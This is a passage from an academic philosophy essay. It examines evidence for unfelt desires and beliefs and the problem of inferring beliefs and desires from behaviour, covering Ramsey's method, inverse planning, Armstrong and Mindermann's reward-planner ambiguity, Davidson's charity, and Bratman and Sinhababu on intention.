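In *Unconscious Affective Responses to Food*, Sato, Sawada and colleagues (2016) flashed photographs of food, or mosaics made by scrambling those photographs, to one side of a screen for 33 milliseconds. After each flash, 34 hungry volunteers rated how much they liked an unfamiliar face with a neutral expression. They rated the faces 0.09 points higher on a 9-point scale after food than after mosaics. When they could see the images and rated them directly, they preferred the food by 3.64 points.

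The volunteers picked out the hidden food only 51% of the time, but they were choosing between two foods of the same type, such as two pizzas. Someone could see that food had appeared and still be unable to say which pizza it was. The test with faces had the same kind of problem. The researchers excluded three people who said they had noticed food and could name several kinds, but others may have glimpsed the food without being confident enough to mention it.

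Sato, Sawada and colleagues (2017) later compared hungry people with a separate group of well-fed people, and found the effect only in the hungry group (*Homeostatic modulation on unconscious hedonic responses to food*). This makes it more likely that the photographs of food affected people because of the food's value to them, rather than because they are more colourful or orderly than the mosaics. A standing desire for food could explain this.

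Even so, the volunteers presumably knew that they were hungry, and they reported liking the faces. They may also have briefly felt pleasure when the food appeared and attributed it to the face. The experimenters didn't ask about their feelings at that moment, so the results can't rule this out. The results support the claim that people can report a preference without noticing what caused it. They are compatible with unfelt liking but don't show that it occurred.

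### Wanting without liking

The drink experiment seemed to change wanting without changing how much people said they liked the taste. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have argued since the 1990s that wanting and liking depend on different systems in the brain. They measure liking in rats by watching the animals' faces. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, as human babies do. These reactions are the evidence that rats with too little dopamine still enjoy tastes, though they barely try to eat.

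Robinson and Berridge (2013) showed that wanting can also appear before any liking. They repeatedly showed rats a metal lever just before squirting extremely salty water into their mouths, and the rats learned to turn away from the lever. The experimenters then gave the rats drugs that made their bodies crave salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed over and nibbled it, though the salt had never tasted good to them.

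This is hard to explain if wanting something is just remembering or expecting that it will be pleasant. A defender of that view could say that the craving changed how pleasant salt seemed when the rats "imagined" it, but we have no independent evidence that they imagined anything. Berridge and Robinson put "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish this process from a conscious desire with a definite goal. They think addictive drugs make the process oversensitive, so that someone may crave a drug more and more without enjoying it more.

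Rats can't report what they feel, so these experiments separate wanting from liking without showing that either is unfelt. More direct evidence comes from a study by Lamb and colleagues (1991), in which men with a history of heroin use could press a lever thousands of times to earn an injection. The men worked for a dose of morphine so weak that they rated its effects no differently from those of a placebo, but they wouldn't work for the placebo.

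Something about the weak dose must have attracted them. It could have been a pleasure they didn't feel, as Carruthers's theory would suggest, or a slight pleasure that the rating scales missed. Or the drug might have strengthened their tendency to press the lever without causing any pleasure. None of these explanations requires an unfelt *desire*. The men knew they were working for an injection, and may well have felt that they wanted it.

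### Hidden coins and primed goals

A reward that people cannot identify might also affect how hard they try. Pessiglione and colleagues (2007) put a small group of volunteers in a brain scanner and showed them a picture of a pound coin or a penny before each trial. The volunteers then squeezed a grip, and the harder they squeezed, the more of the coin's value they won. When the coin appeared for only 50 milliseconds between masking images, they could not say which coin it was, but they still squeezed harder for the pound. Their skin conductance, a sign of arousal, was also higher, and a region deep in the brain that responds to rewards was more active.

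The volunteers knew that they were trying to win money, but they couldn't report the amount at stake. If the result is right, a state that represented this amount worked together with their desire for money to determine how hard they squeezed, which is roughly what a belief does. Bijleveld, Custers and Aarts (2009) found something similar with a memory task. Hidden coins of higher value made people's pupils widen more, a sign of mental effort, but only when the task was hard enough for extra effort to help.

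It still seems too much to say that the volunteers believed a pound was at stake. They presumably wouldn't have bet on it or told a friend. Judged by how freely it combines with other states, which is Stich's test, their state is somewhere between a belief and the visual system's response to a pattern of dots. It is also unclear whether the effect was unfelt, since higher arousal may have made the volunteers feel slightly more eager.

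Other psychologists made larger claims about unconscious goals. In 2001, John Bargh and colleagues reported that people who had seen words such as "win" and "succeed" in one puzzle did better on the next, as if the words had given them a goal they didn't know about. In a famous 1996 experiment, Bargh, Chen and Burrows found that students walked more slowly down a corridor after unscrambling sentences containing words associated with old age.

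Later researchers had trouble repeating these results. Doyen and colleagues (2012) timed walkers with infrared sensors and found no slowing, except when the experimenters expected it. Harris and colleagues (2013) failed twice to reproduce the effect of achievement words. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) reports that independent preregistered studies, in which researchers commit to their methods in advance, have largely failed to reproduce behavioural priming. It also reports that the leading theorists of behavioural priming have mostly abandoned the research.

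Some priming effects have persisted. A review by Weingarten and colleagues (2016) found that primed words had a small average effect on behaviour, and a larger one when the goal mattered to people. The average may be too high if failed studies went unpublished. Payne and colleagues (2016) repeatedly found that people gambled more often after words related to betting were briefly flashed. Winkielman and Gogolushko cite this work as evidence that some priming is reliable.

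The famous cases deserve little weight, but we shouldn't assume that hidden words never affect anyone. Even the successful experiments don't show that someone can pursue a goal without being aware of it. A person who has just seen the word "bet" may decide to bet and know that she wants to, without knowing why the idea appealed to her then.

### Blindsight

In the 1970s, Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues studied a patient known as D.B., who said he saw nothing in part of his field of view. When they persuaded him to guess, he could point to flashes of light there and tell an X from an O far more often than he would have by chance. He was surprised to learn how well he had done. Weiskrantz named this ability blindsight, and many philosophers and scientists came to regard it as the clearest case of perception without consciousness.

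Phillips argued in 2021 that blindsight is severely degraded *conscious* vision. On his view, patients are like Nora's cautious guest. Their experiences are faint and so unlike normal seeing that they are reluctant to call them seeing. This explains why they say no when asked if they saw something but do well when forced to choose. Phillips also cites what patients say when they can answer with more than yes or no. One patient, G.Y., compared his experience of movement to a black shadow moving on a black background.

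Azzopardi and Cowey (1997) found evidence against explaining G.Y.'s results by caution alone. If that explanation were right, his sensitivity (d′) should have been about the same whether he said yes or no to a single display or chose between two. Instead, he was more sensitive when choosing between two, at least for stationary targets, whereas people with normal sight were about equally sensitive in both tasks. Phillips replies that G.Y.'s standard for saying yes may have varied from trial to trial, which would lower his measured sensitivity when he had to say yes or no, but not when he had to choose.

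Michel and Lau (2021) grant that some patients have some awareness of certain things. But they argue that in other cases patients are much less aware than their performance would suggest, and that Phillips can't easily explain all the findings together. They also argue that the threshold for saying yes isn't always just a matter of what people are willing to say, since where the brain sets it may affect what people experience.

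If the guest's brain treats faint signals as noise, perhaps he doesn't see the faces and his denials are accurate. With signal detection theory, we can tell that he sets a high standard, but not whether he sets it before or after he has an experience. Phillips has shown that blindsight is not a clear case of unfelt perception, but I think he hasn't shown that the patients have experiences wherever they perform well.

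Even if blindsight is unfelt, it's doubtful that the patients have unfelt *beliefs* about what is in front of them. Anthony Marcel observed that a thirsty patient won't reach for a glass of water in the blind part of his visual field, even though he could probably guess correctly that it's there. The information doesn't combine with his desires as a belief would.

The patient T.N. is a harder case. Strokes had destroyed his primary visual cortex on both sides, but de Gelder and colleagues (2008) found that he could walk down a cluttered corridor without bumping into anything. They had told him the corridor was empty, and he didn't know he had avoided anything. Something guided his steps, just as Nora's belief about the floor guides hers. But Nora would say the floor is solid if asked, whereas T.N. apparently believed that nothing was in his way. It seems better to say that his visual system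 steered him around the obstacles than that he believed they were there.

### Reasons that people get wrong

People can also be wrong about why they did something they were fully aware of doing. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe asking 52 shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Almost four times as many chose the pair on the far right as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position, and when the experimenters suggested it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices by working out a plausible reason, as an observer would.

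Newell and Shanks (2014) object that position may have affected the choice only indirectly. If shoppers examined the stockings from left to right and tended to prefer the last pair they saw, position explains why that pair seemed best to them. A shopper who says she chose it because it seemed best may still be right about her reason. On the belief-desire model, she wanted the best pair and believed that this was it. The experiment shows that she didn't know what had caused this belief, but it doesn't show that the belief was unconscious.

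In split-brain patients, surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Shevrin and colleagues mention that such a patient may laugh when the right half sees the word "laugh", aware that he is laughing but unable to say why. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described a patient whose right half saw a snowy scene while his left half, which controlled his speech, saw a chicken's claw. His left hand pointed to a picture of a shovel. Asked why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. A state that he couldn't report seems to have guided a sensible choice, and he sincerely gave a different reason. But we can't infer that the state was unfelt, because the right half may have had experiences that the speaking half couldn't describe.

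Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) produced a similar mistake in people with no brain damage. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People detected no more than about a quarter of the switches. On the rest, many confidently gave reasons, some of which could not have been their original ones. One man said he had chosen a woman because he liked earrings, but the woman he had originally chosen wasn't wearing any. The researchers called this "choice blindness".

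The trick shows that people can sincerely give a reason that didn't cause their choice, as Davidson's view allows. But it doesn't show that their real reasons were unconscious when they chose. People may have been aware of their reasons and forgotten them within seconds, particularly since little depended on the choice. Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment, but on some trials an interviewer helped people recall in detail how they had made their choice before asking for their reasons. With this help, people detected 80% of the switches, compared with about a third without it. Many people who seemed to have no access to their choices could therefore recover a good deal about them with help.

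## How can beliefs and desires be worked out from behaviour?

People can be sincere and still wrong about why they chose something, so it would help to work out what they believe and want from what they do. This is difficult because every choice depends on both beliefs and desires. Suppose Nora can have either £4 for certain or a ticket that pays £10 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't, and she doesn't mind which she gets. We can't tell from this alone how confident she is that it will rain, because her indifference also depends on how much more she wants £10 than £4.

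The answer depends on what money is worth to her. Decision theorists use a number called "utility" for how strongly a person favours an outcome. An option's "expected utility" is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the person's credence that it will occur. If Nora is indifferent between two options, their expected utilities should be equal. If her utility is proportional to the amount of money, then 4 = credence × 10, and her credence in rain is 0.4. But each extra pound may be worth less to her than the one before. If her utility is the square root of the amount, then 2 = credence × 3.16, and her credence is about 0.63. So her indifference alone doesn't show whether she thinks rain is likely.

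Changing the prize doesn't help. On either account, Nora would swap a £20 ticket for £8 and a £100 ticket for £40.

### Ramsey's method

Frank Ramsey, who denied that we can measure the strength of a belief by how it feels, solved this problem in "Truth and Probability". He proposed finding one proposition whose probability we can discover without knowing any utilities, using it to measure desires, and then using the desires to measure all other beliefs.

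Ramsey assumed that people choose whatever has the highest expected utility. He knew that this isn't always true, but thought it close enough when people deliberate carefully. Elliott (2017) reports in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality* that Ramsey compared this assumption to Newtonian mechanics, which is still useful although it is false.

We start with something Nora doesn't care about, such as whether a coin will land heads. Ramsey called a proposition like this "ethically neutral". Suppose she would rather have a weekend in Venice than a toaster. We offer her a choice of two gambles. The first gives her Venice if the coin lands heads and the toaster if it lands tails, and the second swaps the prizes. If she thought heads more likely than tails, she would take the first gamble, and if she thought it less likely, she would take the second. If she doesn't mind which gamble she gets, her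 credence in heads must be one half. We can infer this without knowing how much she prefers Venice.

Now we can use the coin to build a scale of utility. We assign 100 to a very good outcome and 0 to a poor one. Then we look for an outcome that Nora would be just as happy to have for certain as to toss the coin for the other two. Since each side of the coin has a probability of one half, this outcome must be worth 50. We can find an outcome worth 75 in the same way, using a toss between the outcomes worth 50 and 100, and continue until the scale is as fine as we need. We can also extend the scale upwards. If Nora would be just as happy to toss the coin for a better outcome or the one worth 0 as to have the one worth 100 for certain, the better outcome is worth 200.

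This is enough to solve the problem about the rain. Let £10 be worth 100 and nothing be worth 0. If Nora's utility is proportional to money, she values a coin toss for £10 at £5. If it is proportional to the square root of money, she values the toss at only £2.50, so £2.50 is worth 50. A toss between £2.50 and £10 is then as good to her as £5.63, which is worth 75, and a toss between £2.50 and £5.63 is as good as £3.91, which is worth 62.5. So £4 is worth slightly more than 62.5, and she must be about 63% confident of rain.

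In general, let P be any proposition, A an outcome in which P is true, and C an outcome in which P is false. Suppose that Nora would be just as happy to have some outcome X for certain as to have A if P is true and C if it isn't. Then:

credence in P = (u(X) − u(C)) / (u(A) − u(C))

Here u stands for utility. If A is worth 100, C is worth 0 and X is worth 70, her credence in P is 70/100, or 0.7. P no longer has to be neutral, because the utilities of A and C already include any value she places on P being true or false.

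The choice of 0 and 100 was arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* compares scales of this kind to the Celsius and Fahrenheit temperature scales. If we double every utility and add 30, then A, C and X are worth 230, 30 and 170, and Nora's credence is 140/200, which is still 0.7.

Ramsey listed eight conditions that a person's preferences must meet for the method to work. One is that if she is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, she is also indifferent between A and C. Another is that between any two outcomes there is one exactly halfway in value, so there must be infinitely many outcomes. He never gave a full proof, because he thought it would be like "working out to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two".

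Nobody's preferences meet these conditions exactly. Bradley argues that we should read them as conditions for measuring beliefs, not as rules that every rational person must follow. That seems the best reading, since a person who can't find an outcome exactly halfway between a toaster and Venice isn't being unreasonable. In *Probability and Partial Belief* (1929), Ramsey gave up his own psychological reading of the numbers and instead took them to describe what it takes to be consistent with the theory that we maximise expected utility.

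### Is anyone indifferent to a coin?

Ramsey needed a neutral proposition because the value of an outcome often depends on what else is true. Suppose we had used rain instead of the coin and offered Nora a choice between two gambles. The first gives her a picnic if it rains and a cinema ticket if it doesn't, and the second gives her the reverse. A picnic in the rain is worth less to her than one in dry weather, so her indifference between the gambles wouldn't show that she thought rain and dry weather equally likely.

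Neutral propositions are hard to define. Ramsey's definition relied on Ludwig Wittgenstein's early view that the world consists of atomic facts, any of which could have been different while all the others stayed the same. An atomic proposition is neutral for Nora if she would be equally happy with any two worlds that differ only in whether it is true. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel objected that almost nothing is neutral in this sense. He didn't care whether the number of hairs on Dan Quayle's head was even, but he would have cared in a possible world where he had bet on it. Elliott answers that the two worlds being compared are supposed to match in every other respect, including who gets paid. The more serious problem is that few philosophers still believe in atomic facts.

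Bradley's definition avoids them. He calls a proposition P neutral if, for any other proposition Q that could be true with or without P, the person is indifferent between Q, Q with P, and Q without P. Elliott shows that no proposition that could be either true or false meets this definition. Suppose P is that the coin lands heads, and Q is that *either* it lands heads and Nora receives $100,000, *or* it doesn't and someone kicks her in the shins. Nora will prefer Q with P, which gets her the money, to Q without P, which gets her the kick. We can construct a similar Q for any such P, even one about a dust storm on Mars, so it doesn't help to say that some propositions come close to being neutral.

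This refutes the definition, but nobody measuring Nora's beliefs would offer her an outcome as contrived as Q. We could require only that P make no difference to the outcomes we actually offer. Elliott accepts that such a restriction blocks his example, but says it gives no positive reason to think that any proposition is neutral for a given person. For measurement, asking for such a reason seems too demanding. Whether a coin lands heads makes almost no difference to how much Nora would enjoy Venice, and a slight error in the scale would do little harm. Elliott's complaint is stronger if we are trying to *define* credence, as Ramsey sometimes seemed to be, because a superstitious woman who cared how every coin landed would presumably still believe some things more firmly than others.

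Elliott's repair does without neutral propositions. Ramsey swapped the same two outcomes between heads and tails, but it is enough to swap outcomes that are equally *good*. Suppose Nora dislikes rain, and we discover that a rainy day with £25 is exactly as good to her as a dry day with £20, and that a rainy day with £5 is as good as a dry day with nothing. We then offer her two gambles:

- £25 if it rains, and nothing if it stays dry
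- £5 if it rains, and £20 if it stays dry

The first gamble gives her a better result if it rains and a worse one if it stays dry. The second does the opposite. She values the two better results equally, and the two worse results equally. So if she is indifferent between the gambles, her credence in rain must be one half, even though she cares about the weather.

For this repair, Elliott has to assume that for any two outcomes, there is a proposition of probability one half that is true in some outcome as good as the first and false in some outcome as good as the second. He calls this a reasonably strong assumption, but it is easier to believe than that Nora is indifferent to something in every respect. Elliott's *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents* (2017) extends this sort of approach to people who often fall short of the usual standards of rationality.

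### Choices that nobody can offer

The repair also depends on knowing how much Nora values money on rainy days compared with dry ones, and we can't learn this from her bets. Suppose she thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely, and money is equally useful to her in both. Another woman thinks the chance of rain is only a quarter, but any sum is worth three times as much to her when it rains, because she will need a taxi. For Nora, a prize on a rainy day counts for 0.5 × 1, and the same prize on a dry day also counts for 0.5 × 1. For the other woman, the two prizes count for 0.25 × 3 and 0.75 × 1, which both equal 0.75. Since each woman gives equal weight to prizes on rainy and dry days, they will make the same choice between any two bets on the weather.

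Leonard Savage avoided this problem by assuming that an outcome has the same utility whatever else is true. His theory has influenced economists and philosophers much more than Ramsey's, but Bradley finds this assumption implausible, since hot chocolate is delightful on a cold evening and sickly on a hot day. Without the assumption, we have to find out whether an extra £10 improves a rainy day more than a dry one. We could do this if each woman could choose between whole outcomes, such as a rainy day with £25 and a dry day with £20, but nobody can offer them that choice because nobody controls the weather.

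Ramsey imagined convincing people that we had "the power of the Almighty". Richard Jeffrey objected that this would change the beliefs we were trying to measure. A woman who thinks we can make it rain, for example, will no longer rely on the forecast. Bradley replies on Ramsey's behalf that we can ask her which of two outcomes she would prefer, without convincing her of anything, and build the scale from her answers. She doesn't have to say *how strongly* she believes or wants anything, which Ramsey thought people couldn't learn by introspection.

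This seems to be the best way to save the method, but it means that beliefs and desires are no longer worked out from behaviour alone. Bradley notes that a procedure based only on observed choices would be "just as applicable to earthworms as to philosophers", whereas his version requires someone who can reflect on her preferences and report them. It would therefore be a poor way to discover a desire that its owner can't report. If the jilted man in Russell's example doesn't know that he wants revenge, he may sincerely answer that he would prefer the woman to be happy.

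### Working backwards from a movement

In ordinary life, we work out what people believe and want without asking them to rank hundreds of gambles. If a woman walking down the street stops, turns round and runs the other way, we immediately think she has changed her mind or finished an errand. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that we do this by applying Bayes' rule to what people do, much as some vision scientists think we apply it to images. An observer starts with a model of how someone with a given goal would plan, and runs it in reverse to find which goals would make the observed action likely.

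People don't always do what is best for their goals, so the model makes better choices more probable without making them certain:

P(choice | goal) = exp(β × utility of that choice) / (the sum of exp(β × utility) over all the options)

"exp" means raising 2.718… to the power that follows. β measures how reliably the person chooses the best option. If β is 0, he chooses at random, and when β is large, he chooses the best option almost every time.

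Suppose Nora's guest takes one of two cups from a tray. The left cup contains tea and the right cup contains coffee. We think he is equally likely to want either. Whichever drink he wants has a utility of 1, the other has 0, and β is 2. If he wants tea, he will take the left cup with a probability of exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)), which is 7.39/8.39, or 0.88. If he wants coffee, he will take it with a probability of 0.12. When we see him take the left cup, by Bayes' rule we should be 0.88 confident that he wants tea. If he comes back and takes the left cup again, we multiply the probabilities. The two choices together have a probability of 0.776 if he wants tea and 0.014 if he wants coffee, so we should now be 0.98 confident that he wants tea.

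Baker and colleagues tested a model of this kind with animations of figures moving through simple mazes. In the model, each step before the goal carried a small penalty, and diagonal steps carried a larger one because they were longer, so an efficient figure would take the shortest path. In three experiments, people judged the figure's goal as it moved, judged its earlier goal in hindsight, or predicted where it would go next. The researchers compared these judgements with the predictions of several versions of the model, including some in which goals could change or involve an intermediate stop. They concluded that, at least for these displays, people infer goals in an approximately rational way.

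Babies seem to do something similar before they can talk. In earlier experiments by György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues, infants between six and twelve months old watched shapes moving around obstacles. Infants who knew any two of three things (the obstacles, the movement and the goal) could infer the third. This suggests that we can recognise a goal without first learning to describe one, though Gergely and colleagues thought that infants at this age may not yet attribute mental states to the shapes.

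The model that Baker and colleagues tested also doesn't work out what an agent believes. They assumed that the figure could see the whole maze, so its beliefs were always true and only its goal was unknown. Nora's guest may be wrong about which cup is which. If there is a 10% chance that he has them the wrong way round, seeing him take the left cup should make us only 0.80 confident that he wants tea. Seeing him do so again raises this to 0.89, but if he never learns what he is drinking, no number of further choices will raise it above 0.9, because a man who wants coffee and thinks it is on the left will also keep choosing the left cup. To do better, we need a different kind of evidence, such as seeing him lift the lids and look inside. Baker and colleagues sketch a fuller model in which what people can see affects what they believe, but they leave it for later work.

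### Mistakes that are not random

The number β allows only for random mistakes. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) points out that most models of this type treat errors as noise in people's actions and leave out mistaken goals and plans.

Noise is a poor explanation of why Nora still carries her teabag every morning to where the kitchen bin used to be. Suppose we start with odds of a million to one against her wanting to carry teabags to an empty corner. With the same utilities as before and a β of 2, each trip is 7.39 times as likely if she wants to go to the corner as if she wants to reach the bin. Over seven mornings, these ratios multiply to about 1.2 million, which slightly outweighs the starting odds, so the model implies that she probably goes to the corner because she wants to.

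We should also allow for the possibility that she acts from habit or forgets that she has moved the bin. Other researchers have built particular failings into their models, such as planning only a few steps ahead or caring too much about the near future. But we need to know which failings to include, and it would be better if we could learn them from people's behaviour along with their desires.

### The guest who always chooses badly

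In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide an agent into a "reward function", which specifies how good each action is in each situation, and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. They show that we can't learn both the reward function and the planner from behaviour alone, because behaviour shows us only what the two produce together.

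Suppose that Nora's guest wants coffee, but that his β is −2 instead of 2. He then systematically chooses what is worse by his own lights, unlike a careless person, whose β would be close to 0. The left cup has a utility of 0 for him and the right cup has a utility of 1, so he takes the left cup with a probability of exp(0) / (exp(0) + exp(−2)), which is 1/1.135, or 0.88. A man who wants tea and usually chooses well, with a β of 2, takes the left cup with the same probability. This holds for any choice we give them, because reversing the signs of both β and the utilities leaves the probabilities unchanged.

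This is worse than the earlier problem about the lids, because no new kind of observation will help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the ambiguity remains even if the observer already knows what the agent would do in every possible situation. They show that *any* reward function fits any behaviour if we combine it with a suitable planner. For example, the guest might want nothing, and his planner might just make him do what he does. Or he might be perfectly rational and at every moment want to do exactly what he is doing.

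Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out these absurd suggestions. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would state it. By this measure, the reversed guest is about as simple as the ordinary one, because "choose the worst" takes no longer to write than "choose the best". The guest who wants nothing is among the simplest of all, because we only have to describe his behaviour and add a zero for his desires.

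Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true explanation of a human being is probably more complicated than these. In one experiment, reminding people of the last digits of their social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate account of someone's desires and biases would have to include thousands of details like this. They admit that this part of their argument is not a proof. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. But we would have to know which explanation was sensible before we could design that language.

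### What could break the tie

The simplest remedy is to assume that β is positive, meaning that people do better than chance at getting what they want. This rules out the reversed guest, but not the guest who wants to do exactly what he is doing, since he never makes a mistake.

We could also limit the desires we attribute to people. Most people want food, comfort and the absence of pain, and Dennett's method starts with desires like these. The reversed version of an ordinary person wants to be hungry, cold and in pain, and fails nearly every time. If we assume that hardly anybody wants such things, we can dismiss him. If we also assume that nobody wants, for its own sake, to carry teabags to an empty corner, we can describe Nora as absent-minded instead of eccentric. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like these "normative", because they include views about what counts as acting rationally.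 They note that people often agree about each other's desires and mistakes, and conclude that people must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone.

If we ask the guest what he wants, his answer is also behaviour that we have to interpret. If he wants coffee but always acts against his own desires, he may say that he wants tea. His answer helps only if we assume that he is trying to tell the truth and is likely to succeed.

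Looking inside an agent's head might help more. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has an excellent hand, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls, so she will take the money if her hand is better. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win, having judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. If we could see that she based her decision on a calculation about the cards, and that she calls when she calculates that she will win, we would conclude that she wants the money.

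This supports functionalists such as Lewis, who hold that what goes on inside an agent matters to what it believes and wants. But we would first have to know which process in Alice's brain is about the cards and which is about Bob. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as the old problem of how a symbol gets its meaning. The problem is serious, but looking inside the agent at least gives us more evidence. A brain state that changes when Alice's cards change, and stays the same when Bob changes his manner, is more likely to be about the cards.

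Some philosophers would say there was never a tie. On the action-based theory of desire, the reversed guest wants tea, since he reliably does what he believes will get him tea, and saying he "really" wants coffee is just a confusing way of describing the same man. On the pleasure-based theory, the two men differ, since one of them is disappointed every time he drinks. The pleasure-based theory seems closer to what we care about if we want to help the guest, because it matters whether he enjoys what we give him. But even the action-based theory doesn't settle whether Nora wants to visit the corner or has forgotten about the bin, since we have to know what she believes before we can say what her beliefs dispose her to do.

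### Davidson's principle of charity

Donald Davidson worked on Ramsey's problem early in his career. In 1956 he and Patrick Suppes published a theorem similar to Ramsey's. Elliott criticises it, like Ramsey's, for relying on neutral propositions. Davidson later turned to the harder case of interpreting someone whose language we don't know.

Suppose a stranger says the same word whenever it rains. We would naturally take it to mean "it is raining", but it could mean "it is dry" if he is always wrong about the weather. His false beliefs would cancel out the unexpected meaning, just as the guest's perverse choices cancel his reversed desires. Davidson's solution was the "principle of charity". We should interpret people, as far as we can, as having mostly true beliefs, being fairly consistent, and wanting things that seem worth wanting, all by our own standards. We can then assume that the stranger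 sees it is raining, and interpret his word as "it is raining".

The principle is the sort of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say we need. If we are charitable about the guest's *choices*, we can rule out a β of −2, but we will favour the man who wants to do whatever he is doing, because he never makes a mistake. To rule him out, we must also be charitable about the guest's *desires*, since that is a strange thing to want. The two kinds of charity can conflict. If we are charitable about Nora's choices, we conclude that she wants to take her teabags to the corner, but if we are charitable about her desires, we conclude that she keeps making a silly mistake. Davidson gives no formula for weighing one against the other.

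Richard Grandy suggested a better rule for such cases, the "principle of humanity", which is that we should attribute to people the beliefs and desires, including mistaken ones, that we would expect to have in their position. Most of us have reached for a light switch that was no longer there, so we can understand what Nora is doing. But the rule works only to the extent that the other person resembles us. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Joan Miller which found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People within one culture also disagree about which choices are rational.

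Davidson thought that if we could not find someone largely consistent and correct, we would have no reason to say that he had beliefs and desires at all, so he didn't regard charity as a guess about human beings that might turn out to be false. This is plausible for the stranger who is wrong about everything and the guest who defeats all his own aims, but much less so for particular mistakes, since a person with thousands of sensible beliefs can be wrong about any one of them. If Nora reaches the corner, sighs and turns round, nearly everyone will say that she wanted the bin. They are assuming that people sigh when they haven't got what they wanted, which is a safe assumption about Nora, but they couldn't have learned it from her behaviour alone.

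## What does the belief-desire model leave out?

To infer Nora's desires from her actions, we have to assume that she acts on beliefs and desires. But her morning trips to where the kitchen bin used to be may be mere habit, which suggests that she doesn't always do so. On Petersson's formulation, beliefs and desires are the only essential elements of motivation. Some critics answer that intention is a third, while others describe actions that seem to need only a belief, only a desire, or neither.

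### Plans that settle a question

A person can want to do something and believe she will do it without yet intending to, though the simple version of the model defines an intention as that desire and belief together. For example, Nora may want a third slice of cake and expect, knowing herself, to eat it, while she is still deciding whether to.

Davidson also came to see that intentions were a problem for his account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention gives the example of someone who intends to write a book review but hasn't opened the book. There is no action yet for a desire and a belief to explain. Davidson called this state "pure intending" and saw no reason to deny that it is also present when the person writes the review.

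In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) starts from intentions for the future because he thinks people are above all planners. Suppose two trains to London suit Nora equally well. Her desires and beliefs don't favour either train, but she settles on the 9:15 and can then ask a friend to meet it. Bratman (1987) later describes intentions as elements of partial plans, which help us organise what we do over time and with other people.

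Bratman argues that because plans have this use, our intentions should be consistent in a way that our desires need not be. He can want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing that he can't do both, but he would be irrational if he intended to do both.

Intentions also end deliberation. Bratman's strongest desire may be to go to the Tanner library at noon, but he might still be seriously considering a concert. Once he intends to go to the library, he starts working out which bus to take. He says the intention "resists reconsideration", meaning that he stops considering the concert unless he learns something new.

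### Building intentions out of desires and beliefs

Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, replies with a more careful definition. To intend something, a person must desire it and believe that a situation will arise in which acting a certain way would make it more likely. If she came to believe that the situation had arrived, the desire and belief would also have to make her start acting without further reasoning. This definition gives the right result for the cake, because Nora would still have to make up her mind. It also covers the unwritten review, because the situation can lie in the future.

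Bratman could object that "without any further reasoning" tacitly assumes that the agent has settled the question. Sinhababu can reply that the phrase describes only how the desire and the belief are positioned to cause action, and doesn't introduce a mental state besides those two.

Sinhababu thinks there is little to explain about why we don't constantly reconsider our intentions, since we don't constantly reconsider our beliefs either. He thinks one intention excludes another because of what people believe about their own future. A man who intends to be in the library at noon normally believes he will be there, so he can't sensibly plan to be at a concert then. The belief would rule out other plans even without the intention. If he expected a strange urge to carry him to the library at noon, he would make no other plans for that time, even though he has no wish to go now.

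Michael Ridge suggests that an intention includes a further desire, not to deliberate any more. Sinhababu objects that desires direct our attention to whatever might satisfy or frustrate them, so a person with this desire would keep watching herself for signs of deliberation. Ridge could say that the desire is unconscious, but Sinhababu seems right that this is ad hoc without an explanation of why it would be unconscious.

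Sinhababu also thinks his account explains why intentions sometimes don't last. Susie has decided to leave Robert, knowing exactly how he will plead with her and how blue his eyes are. When she sees and hears him, she changes her mind, though she has learned nothing new. On Sinhababu's account, vivid sights and sounds strengthen a desire, so an intention is only as stable as the desires behind it. Bratman claims only that people with intentions *tend* not to reconsider, so her case doesn't refute him, but Sinhababu says more about when the tendency will fail.

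The case of the two trains is harder for Sinhababu to explain. He says that when two desires are almost equally strong, slight fluctuations can make a person switch intentions, as when a woman on her way to the bar wavers between vodka and tequila. On his account, Nora should waver in the same way, but many people in her position would pick a train and think no more about it. Sinhababu could answer that she has connected her desire to reach London with a belief about the 9:15, and has had no occasion to connect it with the other train. But then she keeps to the 9:15 because of a record of what she settled on, which is close to what Bratman means by a plan.

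Another test of the definition is Bratman's case of a man who plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. He knows the machines are linked so that he can't hit both targets, but each shot is difficult and there is a prize for hitting either, so it makes sense to try for both. If he hits one, he hits it intentionally. Bratman argues that the man can't have intended to hit both, since that would be irrational and he is behaving sensibly. On Sinhababu's definition, however, he does intend to hit each target, because he wants to hit it and believes that aiming at it makes this more likely.

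Sinhababu can accept this. He already holds that a basketball player who shoots from beyond halfway in the last second intends to score, even though he expects to miss. The man at the machines doesn't believe that he will hit either target, so he has no inconsistent beliefs about the future. But then part of the dispute is about the word "intention", which Sinhababu uses for some states that may reasonably conflict and Bratman uses only for states that belong in a single plan.

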